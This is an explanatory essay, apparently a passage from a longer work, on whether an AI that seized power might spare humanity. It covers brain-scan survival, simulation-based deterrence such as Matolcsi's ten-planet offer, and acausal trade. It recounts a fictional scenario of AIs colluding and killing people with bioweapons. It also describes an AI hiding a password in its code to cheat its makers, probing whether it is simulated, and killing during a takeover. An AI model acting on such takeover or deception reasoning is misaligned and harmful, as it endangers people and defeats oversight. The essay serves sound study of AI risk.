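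Research on brain preservation might also help people whose brains are not already in storage. If people had worked out how to preserve a brain quickly and cheaply, an AI that lacked the ability or time to scan everyone could preserve their brains instead of letting them rot. Not everyone would want that. Nectome offers to cremate clients if their continued survival looks too dangerous, for example because a malicious AI might get hold of them.

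### Whether a stored person has survived

This matters to the people whose minds are stored only if the mind that wakes up is theirs. Philosophers hold roughly three views. On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, you survive as long as someone has your memories and character, connected to you in the right way. On the bodily view, you are a living human animal and survive only as long as that animal does. A third view, common in many religions, is that you are or have a soul, which no scan could capture.

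| What happens | Psychological view | Bodily view | Soul view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone repairs a preserved brain and body and wakes the person | Survival, if the memories are intact | Survival, if the same animal lives again | Survival, if the soul returns |
| Someone runs a scan after the brain is gone | Survival, on most versions | Death, followed by a replica | Death, unless the soul can move to a machine |
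| Someone runs two copies of the scan | Disputed | Death, followed by two replicas | Survival in one copy at most |
| Nobody ever runs the scan | Death | Death | Death of the body, whatever becomes of the soul |

Two copies of the same person are a problem for the psychological view, because both have an equal claim to be the original, yet they are two people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that being succeeded by people with your memories and character is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there are two of them. Such copying would probably be common after a takeover, because data is easy to copy and an AI could sell the same scan to every alien civilization it met.

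*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, has two endings. In the darker one, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to build a joint successor, which runs a booming economy until people get in the way of its factories. In mid-2030 it quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". A footnote says this means only a few people actually died, but qualifies the claim twice with "arguably".

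The footnote could be right only if something like the psychological view is true and somebody eventually runs the scans. The story doesn't say that anyone does. Five years later, the scans are in a memory bank with those of other animals, while bioengineered creatures sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do. These creatures resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. The AIs evidently had some use for beings like us, but they created a substitute to fill that role, much as Soares would predict.

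Soares counts everyone in this story as dead, whatever happens to the scans later. Under Greenblatt's definition, a paused upload counts as dead only if nobody ever restarts it, so their status is not yet settled. In the story, no aliens are expected within 50 million light years of the galaxy's edge. If the AIs have no use of their own for the scans, nobody could know for at least 50 million years whether, by this definition, these people had died in 2030.

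The ending is one possible outcome of a takeover, not a prediction for most of them. A reader asked why AIs whose drives were so entangled with human values would kill everyone and then build imitations. One of the scenario's authors replied that the story shows a fairly grim case, and that the AIs could quite plausibly care enough to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps with decent though strange and powerless lives.

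## Simulations that reward an AI for sparing people

An AI that had just taken over might also spare people because it suspected its world was a simulation run by someone who would reward it for doing so. It would only have to find the simulation likely enough and the reward large enough. It wouldn't have to care about people, or wait hundreds of millions of years for an alien buyer.

### Nelson's promise

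Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the future of technology. He imagined two versions of the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, a rogue AI's only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it.

Nelson planned to make a public promise. If the friendly AI came first, he would ask it around 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations, and run it up to the moment of decision. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it held back and made itself friendly, but switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy mankind. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet and couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy, so it might hold back too.

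In a second promise, Nelson said he would have the friendly AI work out which promise would have best deterred the rogue AI, and would then act as if he had made that one.

Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, acknowledged an earlier version of the idea that involved humans instead of AIs. In a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, in an exact duplicate of his surroundings, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga himself wouldn't surrender. An AI might likewise follow the argument and still refuse to act on it.

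In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom briefly listed the idea among ways to control an AI through incentives and called it "anthropic capture". Turchin built on Nelson's version in his letter to future AI, and added that the AI might be inside several nested simulations, so escaping one wouldn't prove that it had reached base reality.

### Ten planets for mercy

David Matolcsi worked out the fullest version in September 2024, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He was answering an essay in which Soares argued that nobody could trick a superintelligence into submission with clever simulations. The proposal runs as follows:

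1. A civilisation like ours solves alignment and spreads over a large part of the universe.
2. It simulates many worlds that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool only a young AI, one that can conquer a planet but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If computers can't manage this, the civilisation sets aside physical planets under a sky of fake stars.
3. In some of these worlds, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators want it to stop other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
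4. The AI has to bind itself before it is clever enough to discover where it is. If it starts testing whether its world is real before then, it forfeits the reward.
5. The simulators reveal themselves. They give an AI that complied ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes short of torturing anyone. One that didn't comply can expect a server to run on at best.

A young AI in base reality has the same evidence and faces the same choice, so it should comply too. As it spreads across galaxies that no simulator would bother to compute, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, but by then it will already have bound itself. Without the deadline in the fourth step, it could wait until it was sure and then take the Earth.

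Matolcsi would give the full ten planets to an AI that left everyone alone, and fewer in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would still give two planets if some humans lived on in freedom, or if the AI killed everyone but ran their uploads, provided the uploads had experiences like those of living people. An AI could earn up to ten more planets by improving the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't really object to.

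Soares objected that nobody knows how to specify what people really want. Matolcsi replies that he isn't asking for an ideal future, and that the AI only has to guess what the simulators would reward, much as it guessed throughout its training what people would approve of.

### When sparing people pays

Take an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and so values every planet equally. Let q be its probability of being in one of these simulations, and assume for now that it is otherwise in base reality. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability q and loses the Earth with probability 1 − q. Sparing people pays when

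10q > 1 − q, so when q > 1/11

or about 9%. The AI could think it ten times likelier that its world is real and still, just barely, break even.

The number of simulations affects q. Suppose that a share p of civilisations like ours solve alignment, that each of those runs N simulations and that the rest lose to a misaligned AI. If the AI thinks itself equally likely to be in any of these positions, then

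q = pN / (pN + 1 − p)

and sparing people pays when 10pN > 1 − p. If one civilisation in ten succeeds, a single simulation each is just enough. If one in a hundred succeeds, each has to run ten and set aside 100 planets. Soares thinks successes could be so rare that the survivors couldn't afford the price.

For this kind of AI, only the total reward matters. A million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same to it as one that gives it ten million, which is why Soares says the number of simulations doesn't matter to the argument. Matolcsi agrees that this is true for an ideal reasoner, but he would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might reason more like a person and respond to the thought that it was probably in a simulation.

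But a patient AI also loses at least 10 billion stars from the month's delay. Even if it valued a star no more than a planet, ten planets would satisfy it only if it put the chance that its world was real below one in a billion. In general, if sparing people loses the AI c in base reality and gains it R in a simulation, it should spare them when

q > c / (c + R)

To bring the threshold back to 1/11, the simulators would have to give the AI ten times what it loses by sparing people. That is two or three galaxies, or about one part in 6 billion of a universe like ours.

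Matolcsi accepts that the reward would have to make up for the delay. He estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million, even with expanding aliens nearby. He thinks people alive today care enough about their families and friends to set aside a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources, which would again be ten times the loss. The correction therefore makes the AI's loss from sparing people far larger than the ten planets suggest, but the reward could still outweigh it if successful civilisations aren't too rare.

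### An AI that only wants to survive

Some AIs might care only about their own survival, or about one large but limited task. They would have little use for extra galaxies, so Matolcsi thinks people could ask them for much more. He would ask such an AI to build a successor that is aligned with humanity and has a safeguard protecting the old AI, then hand over power.

| What the AI does | Chance of survival in a simulation | Chance of survival in base reality |
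|---|---|---|
| Hands power to an aligned successor that protects it | 100% | High, if the safeguard works |
| Keeps power but spares people | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Harms people needlessly | At most 25% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose the safeguard works 99% of the time and an AI that keeps power is certain to survive in base reality. Handing over power then raises the AI's chance of survival by 50 percentage points in a simulation and lowers it by one point in base reality, so it should hand over power if q is above about 2%. If the AI instead kept power, and living humans had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it, sparing them would improve its odds as long as q was above about four in a billion.

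Nelson noticed in 2007 that the AI has another option. It could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its younger self and let every copy live. A young AI that expected this might conclude that it was probably one of those copies and would survive no matter what it did. Matolcsi doesn't know how to assess this strategy. He points out that sparing people would still be worthwhile for such an AI, because it would lose almost nothing and would do better if the simulators turned out to be human.

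### How the plan could fail

The AI might detect the simulation. A correspondent of Nelson's suggested that it could use as much computing power as possible to see whether its universe ran out. Matolcsi thinks detection very unlikely, because the simulators would control the AI's senses, could interfere with its thoughts, and might live in a universe with different physics. His rules also discourage testing, because an AI that tests first gets no planets if it is in a simulation and keeps the Earth if it isn't, the same result as refusing outright.

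Working out who is running the simulation may be harder. In a comment on Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Michael Vassar suggested that the AI might have reason to expect a simulator that doesn't reward friendliness. Soares likewise sees no particular reason for simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi answers that the successful descendants of a species like ours have an obvious interest in this moment of history, and at least as good a reason to simulate it as a victorious AI has.

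Indifferent simulators weaken the plan less than they seem to. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance it is in a simulation that rewards sparing people, a 5% chance it is in base reality, and a 90% chance it is in a simulation whose creators don't care. On average, it would gain half a planet by sparing people and lose a twentieth of one, so it should still spare them. Only simulators who reward something incompatible with sparing people count against doing so. Vassar worried that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward from one of them could outweigh everything else.

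Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If AIs usually win, they have far more resources than the surviving humans and could run enough low-compute simulations to far outnumber the human ones. But unless those simulations also offer a reward, they belong with the indifferent 90%. Matolcsi thinks AIs would struggle to offer more than humans, some of whom would give far more than one planet to save the Earth. A paperclip AI would also make no extra paperclips by giving planets to younger copies of itself.

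An AI might also ignore the argument. Nelson feared that its developers would build in the assumption that its world was real, or that it would destroy humanity before considering the question. Matolcsi suspects that an AI too practical for such reasoning wouldn't manage a takeover, but he notes that some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously. This is probably the most serious of these failures, because the simulators' rewards can't influence an AI that doesn't believe the simulators exist.

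Some AIs would want rewards that it would be wrong to give them. An AI trained on human data might have strong wishes about people, and fulfilling them across ten planets could be an atrocity. Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI liked as much. For example, he might offer an AI that loved hunting foxes 30 planets of robot foxes that felt nothing instead of ten planets of real ones. He accepts that no compromise would satisfy some AIs. Such an AI could foresee this, so the prospect of a reward would give it no reason to spare people.

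The offer also does little to prevent killing during the takeover. Suppose an AI thinks its world is equally likely to be simulated or real, and that killing half of humanity would improve its chances of winning. The killing would lose it five planets in the simulation, but winning in base reality would gain it at least 10²¹ stars, so the killing would be justified if it raised the AI's chances by about five parts in 10²¹. Matolcsi concedes that the AI might well bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power, though he thinks it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason.

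Finally, the winners might not keep the pledge, because once they are safe, they may see no reason to give up good planets for people in other worlds. Wei Dai, who is known for his work on decision theory, compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books, and said that nobody today can bind the people of that future. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep such a vow if it took only one part in 100 million of his money. Wei Dai doubted this, because even a small share would mean a great many lives to future people who wanted to fill the universe with good lives. If the AI thinks the winners have an even chance of keeping the pledge, the threshold in the ten-planet case rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

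### Whether the offer is a threat

Nelson's plan included a punishment, which a good reasoner may have grounds to ignore. Others have reason to threaten an AI only if they think it might give in. One reader of Nelson's plan suggested that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. The simulators would discover this when they ran their copy of the AI, so they would know that their threat was useless.

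This defence works only if the simulators then give up. Suppose the rogue AI has a 90% chance of finishing its calculation if it seizes the Earth and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If the simulators switch off every copy that attacks, and q is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, seizing the Earth anyway gives it a chance of 0.9 × (1 − q). That exceeds 60% only when q is below a third. An AI that learned from internet text would also have come across the idea long before it could rewrite itself.

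Matolcsi accepts that a smart AI might refuse to yield to threats, but denies that his offer is one. A threat leaves whoever refuses it worse off than if nobody had approached them. Without the simulators, a simulated paperclip AI wouldn't exist, and if it refuses the offer, it still gets a quiet retirement on a server. He thinks most AIs would be glad that someone had run the simulations, because that gives them a chance to get more of what they want. He also rules out torture on moral grounds.

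His reply is convincing for an AI that wants paperclips but weaker for one that wants to survive. He would switch off at least three-quarters of the simulated AIs that wanted to survive and harmed people. An AI that cared above all about staying alive could reasonably regard that as a threat, even though a one-in-four chance of survival may be better than never having existed.

Another participant warned that anyone who fools a young superintelligence should expect adult ones to retaliate. Matolcsi said that despite his title, which borrows a word from Soares, he isn't trying to fool anyone, because the planets are real and an AI that fully understood the offer would still have reason to accept it.

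### The people and AIs inside

These simulations would require creating whole worlds set just before a catastrophe. Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer to fill the worlds with figures that act like people but feel nothing, or with willing actors from outside the simulation. If an AI could tell the difference, he would use real people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for whatever they suffered. He recognises that some people don't believe every harm can be compensated.

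The fallback of using physical planets fits this rule poorly, because creatures that evolve naturally on a planet aren't actors and presumably have feelings. The simulators would have to let an AI conquer them before judging it.

The simulators cannot use an actor for the AI itself either. If they refused to create AIs with feelings, an AI that had feelings would know that its world was real, and the plan would fail. Matolcsi therefore accepts duties towards every simulated AI, including those that refuse the offer.

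Matolcsi's rule also means that the simulations wouldn't deter some AIs. Suppose an AI is constantly miserable and could never be glad to have been created, but still wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It could reason that decent simulators would never have made it, so it must be in base reality and can safely kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would rather accept this risk than break the rule.

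The plan might also encourage takeovers, since it rewards AIs that carry them out. To prevent this, Matolcsi would reward a capable AI at least as much if it chose not to scheme and let people train it to share their values. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before this training and revive that copy outside the simulation.

Anyone who wants to maximize the happiness in the universe would reject the trade, because the winners give up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi proposes the trade for a more ordinary reason, which is that he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

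If the argument should persuade an AI that it may be in a simulation, it should persuade people too. Matolcsi thinks humans have one piece of evidence against this that an AI lacks, because each of us knows we are conscious and he probably wouldn't put conscious humans in his simulations. He tentatively concludes that the possibility of being in a simulation shouldn't change how people act.

### Simulations that alter logic

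An AI might calculate that humans never had a realistic chance of solving alignment, and conclude that no human descendants exist to simulate it. Matolcsi suggested several ways to make it doubt that conclusion. The simulators could put the AI among humans less competent than the real ones, or in a universe far smaller than the real one. They could also tamper with its thinking so that it wrongly concluded humans had no chance. Then an AI in base reality that reached the same conclusion couldn't fully trust it. Matolcsi was uneasy about tampering with a creature's mind, and thought the other methods might be enough.

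*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, an essay from April 2025, describes much more extensive tampering, in which the simulators edit their subjects' minds so that mathematics and logic appear different. In one example, elderly women who have mastered magic rule their world, and whenever they reason about the universe, the simulators make them believe that magic is mathematically necessary. The women think their power is absolute. The simulators watch how the women treat the weak, replace anyone the women decide to torture with an actor, and later give the women more resources in the real world if they were merciful.

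An AI that learned of such tests couldn't rule out being in one, even if it had apparently proved that AIs always defeat their makers. According to the essay, even a remote possibility of being in a test would be enough to make the AI spend a billionth of the universe on kindness.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects the norms of powerful beings elsewhere. This argument does not rely on testing the AI in simulations.

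One reader objected that a civilisation which had never faced an alignment problem would have no reason to run karma tests. The essay's author replied that any conflict in which one side fears total defeat would provide a reason.

Matolcsi, who joined the discussion, had a more basic doubt. Even in his own version, the AI has to guess that the simulators care about humans rather than octopuses, or rocks that some crystal people don't want broken. An AI that distrusts logic has even less basis for that guess. The author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker agent, since there are around 10²² stars to share. Matolcsi replied that if the AI can't be sure what counts as an agent, or whether it also owes something to agents that don't yet exist, there may not be enough stars for everyone.

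His objection is strong because the altered logic protects the plan against an AI that is certain humans could never have won, but undermines the reasoning that was supposed to make the AI spare people. Matolcsi himself thought such trades might be worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work at all.

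## Trade with civilisations that can never be contacted

Someone might also reward an AI for sparing people without ever meeting or simulating it. This would be an acausal trade, in which each side can rely only on its model of what the other would do. Matolcsi regards his simulations as roughly equivalent to such a trade. He added them because some AIs might take the possibility of being in a simulation more seriously than a bare prediction.

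### A trade without messages

In a hypothetical case, two regions of space are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. In one, people built an aligned AI and now control billions of galaxies. In the other, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has taken over, and it would have to give up one galaxy to spare the people there. The successful civilisation would give as many as 100 galaxies to save those people. It decides to fill 10 of its galaxies with paperclips, but only if it predicts that the distant AI will spare the people in its region.

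Each cell shows what the civilisation and then the AI gains or loses, counted in galaxies.

| | AI spares its people | AI kills its people |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation makes paperclips | +90, +9 | −10, +10 |
| Civilisation makes none | +100, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both do better in the top left cell than in the bottom right. But the AI gets one more galaxy by killing the people in its power, whatever the civilisation does, and the civilisation gets ten more by making no paperclips, whatever the AI does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off. Neighbours could solve it with a contract, but parties who can't communicate can only predict each other, so whether they trade depends on their theory of rational choice.

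Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. An AI that follows this theory kills the humans under its control, because it can't affect the distant civilisation and so can't earn a reward by sparing them. The exception is an AI that thinks the civilisation may be simulating it, because sparing humans could then cause the civilisation to reward it.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. If the civilisation predicts well, the AI's decision to spare its people is evidence that the paperclips exist. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right. Sparing people is then better when

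10p − 1 > 10(1 − p), so when p > 0.55

Under updateless decision theory and its relative, functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its kind of reasoning does everywhere, including inside someone else's prediction. Such an agent usually favours these trades too. But both theories are unfinished, because nobody has worked out what it means to suppose that a calculation had come out differently. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, said in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that he no longer fully endorses it, though he knows of no better specific approach.

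### Why good decision theory doesn't make an AI generous

Some people concluded from these theories that good reasoning would lead a superintelligence to leave humanity a few stars. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argued that they had misunderstood why agents that follow these theories cooperate.

His starting point is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to take that box alone, and you may also take a second box that always contains $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, you should leave the $1,000 when

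p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

or when p is above 50.05%. But if the predictor had filled the first box no matter what it expected, you should take both. In the same way, an agent that cooperates with a good predictor will cheat a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's choice. (It might treat the rock well if most of the opponents it expected to meet would punish it for cheating rocks.)

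Soares thinks people who release an AI are in the rock's position. Suppose you examine an AI and guess that there is a 50% chance it will later hand over half the universe. You expect to get a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than your chances with the next AI, so you release it. But you would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, and by keeping the whole universe it would have made twice as many paperclips as an AI that handed over half. An AI therefore gains nothing by keeping the bargain unless people can tell in advance whether it will.

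An honest AI has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but every AI has a stronger reason to make its mind seem easy to read. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its code that people don't understand. The AI would cooperate with alien superintelligences, because they could find the password, but would cheat the humans who missed it.

Soares argues that people who could read an AI's distant intentions wouldn't need to bargain with it, because they could use the same skill to build an aligned AI. They would also have to specify what they wanted in terms the AI couldn't misread, which is a large part of the alignment problem. If another team had a similar AI nearly ready, that AI could offer to take a smaller share.

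An AI should give people a share c of the universe only if ε, the chance that their decision to release it really depended on its later conduct, is greater than c. A single star is about one part in 2⁷⁵, so to refuse people even that, the AI would have to be as sure that they hadn't understood it as it would be that 75 fair coins wouldn't all land heads. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become that sure by studying how people think and noticing that they never looked in the right place. A month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion, so to refuse the delay it would only have to be as sure as it would be that 36 coins wouldn't all land heads.

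Greenblatt agrees that Soares's essay argues well against an AI giving up a large share of its resources, but objects that it also seems to argue against giving up a tiny share. He thinks somebody else could compensate the AI for a tiny share. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, he imagined an AI that gives up less than a hundred-millionth of its universe to keep people alive and receives a millionth of an equally large universe elsewhere. The people who carelessly released the AI wouldn't have to understand it, as long as its distant trading partners did.

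Soares had considered outside help too, but mostly as a trade that compensates the AI for giving up half a universe. He argued that nobody would have a reason to offer that much here, because the AI's takeover has made paperclips especially easy to produce here and happy people hard to produce. His argument is much weaker against a trade for a month's delay, which would require the AI to give up 30 billion times less. For small trades, he instead doubts that distant benefactors would choose us, because their generosity has to cover everything they care about, and they might equally want the AI to build giant gold obelisks.

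Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out in the same discussion that trade only moves resources from worlds where alignment succeeded to worlds where it failed, so it requires alignment to succeed in at least some worlds.

### Branches where humanity succeeded

The most obvious benefactors are other versions of us. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of history. Each branch has a weight that works like a probability. People in a branch where alignment succeeded might give up resources to rescue a branch where they or their friends were about to die.

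Soares doubts that these branches have enough weight. Someone who gives humanity an even chance of success may be unsure whether alignment is so easy that nearly every branch succeeds or so hard that nearly every branch fails, rather than believing that half of all branches succeed. If we then learn that an AI has taken over, it becomes much more likely that nearly every branch fails.

To show the problem, Soares supposes that humanity could have succeeded only with 75 lucky coin-flips. The successful branches then have a combined weight of

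(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / (4 × 10²²)

compared with the branches that failed. By Ord's estimate, the reachable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars. So even if the successful branches gave up everything they owned, they could compensate the AI for about one star. Soares chose 75 because it marks this limit, not because he had estimated the number of flips. He suspects that the branches closest to the victims have even less weight.

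Keeping people alive requires a delay as well as a star. If the successful branches have weight w and offer a share s of their universe, the AI gains by accepting a loss c when

w × s > c

The table below shows the longest delay they could compensate for, using Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion for each year of delay. The last column uses the ten-millionth that Matolcsi thinks people today would be willing to give.

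| Lucky flips needed | Weight of success | Delay if they give everything | Delay if they give a ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million years | 6 months |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 5,000 years | 4 hours |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 5 years | 15 seconds |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | Under 2 days | A hundredth of a second |
| 75 | 1 in 4 × 10²² | 4 millionths of a second | Practically none |

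At Matolcsi's exchange rate, the successful branches can trade for a month only if success needed no more than 12 lucky flips. Soares's argument therefore doesn't require as many as 75.

Matolcsi answered that the number of flips depends on when the count starts. Soares had spoken of branches that split off at the "last minute", which Matolcsi first took to mean the last 60 seconds. He said that in most branches that split off today, someone two years from now will have his memories and identity card and will want to save the other versions of him. Five years also seemed to him long enough for chance to matter. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, or El Salvador might legalise experiments on designer babies that turned out to work.

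He then considered the quantum events of 50 years ago, which helped determine whether Soares or a less able sibling was born. If all the quantum events since then could change humanity's chances by at most one part in 2⁷⁵, Soares's whole career could change them by no more than that, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets.

Greenblatt supposed that a takeover would be one part in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never existed, and that a single random event 35 years ago could decide whether somebody like him was born. Successful branches that split off then should have a weight of at least about one in 10 billion, far more than one in 2⁷⁵. Many people now over 50 would exist in both sets of branches, so people in the successful ones would still have personal reasons to trade. For a split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined ten random events that keep Soares healthy for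 one extra week of work, which gives a weight of about one in 10 trillion.

This is a good answer to the figure of 75, but it doesn't show that the trade would work. At a weight of one in 10 billion, winners who gave a ten-millionth of their universe could compensate for less than two seconds. Greenblatt conceded that such a weight would be "rough from a trade perspective", and Matolcsi said much the same of one in a billion. Their arguments set only a lower limit, so the real weight could be far higher, but neither showed that it is.

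In the 2024 discussion, Soares agreed that 75 coin-flips would very likely have been enough 50 years earlier, because they could have changed who was born. If the flips started in 2024, his best guess was that saving humanity would take more than 75, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He said that people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching look "very, very dead".

Branches that split off from ours centuries ago would include more successes, but their inhabitants would be strangers to us and would have many more failed histories to rescue. They would be rescuing others out of something closer to charity than self-interest.

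Matolcsi thinks our willingness to make such a trade if we succeed is evidence that people in other branches would make it for us, so the decision that saves us is partly ours. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child may reason a little like the fireman but deserves almost none of the credit.

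### A pool of civilisations that insure one another

The compensation doesn't have to come from humans. Greenblatt suggested that civilisations that don't yet know whether they will keep control of their AIs could in effect insure one another. Those that kept control would compensate the AIs that had taken over elsewhere for sparing their makers.

Soares summed up the proposal with an example. Each member offers a millionth of its resources if it succeeds, and one member in a thousand does. For each failed civilisation, the pool then has about a billionth of a universe. The AI spends only a thousandth of that on its people, and the rest covers the difficulties of such a distant trade and makes the offer better than its rivals:

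1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

A trillionth of the reachable universe contains at least a billion stars, far more than humanity would need to live on, but it makes up for less than two days of delay. To cover a month, members would have to offer about 17 millionths, or the AI would have to accept a smaller margin. If the AI gave up nearly the whole billionth, it could wait almost five years. The pool could therefore secure people's survival only if the thousandfold margin, which is a guess, is too high.

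Why would a civilisation that has succeeded pay for insurance it no longer needs? Soares said that people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at ten, before his first cigarette. For a closer comparison with civilisations, he imagined a society in which everyone has a one-in-ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. At ten, many would gladly promise a millionth of that fortune in exchange for very good health insurance in case they stayed poor.

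They disagree about a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin, tells you it landed tails and asks you for $100. He says that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, provided he predicted that you would pay on tails. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay, because a policy of paying does better on average. Anthony DiGiovanni, another participant in the 2024 discussion, rejects this. He cares only about the real world, where the coin landed tails, and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about the world where it landed heads.

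Soares agrees that trades of this kind make sense in some cases. But he thinks a competent civilisation would be suspicious of an insurance policy that looks good only to those who don't think hard about it. By the time it could consider the offer, it would know that it was competent, and that knowledge would be hard to separate from its ability to reason. JamesFaville, who joined the thread later, replied that the successful civilisation's AI would make the decision, and that a superintelligence could set aside the question of its makers' competence without reasoning badly.

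Soares also worries that members would fail together. Suppose there is a 15% chance that alignment is easy enough for nearly every member to succeed and an 85% chance that only one in a billion does. The average success rate is about 15%, but almost all takeovers happen in the hard case. In that case, the pool would have a millionth of the money in Soares's example, enough for about a sixth of a second.

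Greenblatt thinks this is too pessimistic. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at roughly 85%, and argued that even someone with that view should expect that, in nearly all cases, more than one in a thousand similar civilisations would avoid a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at 35% himself, and guessed that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of similar civilisations would avoid one.

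JamesFaville went further, arguing that an updateless AI could act as if it hadn't yet learned how difficult alignment is. It would spare people in the hard case in exchange for what humans would give it in the easy case, even if the easy case turned out to exist nowhere. Humanity's bargaining power would then depend on something like the 15% chance of success that a less informed observer would have given it, not on one part in 2⁷⁵. The idea is coherent, but it needs an AI that will give up real galaxies for paperclips it can prove nobody will ever make, and updateless decision theory is least settled in such cases.

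The AI will choose whichever offers gain it the most, and other bidders may want things that are incompatible with leaving people alone. Greenblatt mentioned aliens who would offer a great deal to use the original population in rituals, though he noted that uploads can be copied, so several buyers could have the same people. The insurers also have other uses for their resources. A successful civilisation might see that a small group of its own rebels had nearly launched an AI too early. It could insure itself against that AI, whose wishes it could work out, before it spent anything on strangers. Soares expects such opportunities to use up the budget. He also suspects that alien insurers might buy the wrong thing, such as freedom and a fixed allowance of wishes for each person, which many people wouldn't survive.

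### Which AI to pay

To trade with our AI, the distant civilisations also have to know what it wants. One participant supposed that describing a misaligned AI takes 100 yes-or-no facts. There would then be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible AIs, and no civilisation would have enough resources to trade with them all.

Matolcsi answered that no single civilisation has to reward every possible AI. Each successful branch could use a quantum device to choose one AI at random and reward only that one. An AI that takes over in one of every 2¹⁰⁰ failed branches would then be rewarded in one of every 2¹⁰⁰ successful ones. The two fractions cancel, so the AI faces the same trade as if it were the only one.

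This works only if the winners choose each AI about as often as it really arises. Soares argued that they couldn't, because distant civilisations could invent plausible AIs but wouldn't know which ones history actually produced. He compared the task to describing a gas that started out compressed in the corner of a box and spread through it long ago. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the particles, but finding one of the few that would lead back to the corner if you ran the laws of physics in reverse is vastly harder.

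Entropy measures this kind of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin flip. If the winners' guesses have N more bits of entropy than the real range of AIs, only about one part in 2ᴺ of the resources they offer reaches AIs that exist. Ten extra bits would shrink the insurance pool's two days to less than three minutes. Soares guessed that even a superintelligence that devoted a star's worth of resources to the problem might be left with 50 extra bits, and he thought 1,000 quite possible. If one branch in a billion succeeds, that counts for another 30 bits, because the odds are about the same as 30 coin flips all landing heads. Together with the 50 extra bits, that makes 80, and the winners can't offer enough to trade for a single star.

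Matolcsi replied with an example in which only two AIs exist. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality, and the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation that aliens are running in another galaxy. Their histories are different, and neither can tell whether it is the real AI or the simulated one. God tells both that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up one simulated planet, and that the real AI will get nothing for giving up one of its own. Each has an even chance of gaining ten planets and an even chance of losing one, so both should give up a planet. The aliens thus influence the paperclip AI without having modelled it.

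Soares thought the trick was telling the AIs that there were only two of them. If an AI weren't told this, it would have to consider how unlikely the simulators were to choose its particular world out of 2ᴺ candidates. Unless the simulators ran an enormous number of simulations, the AI would be almost certain that its world was real.

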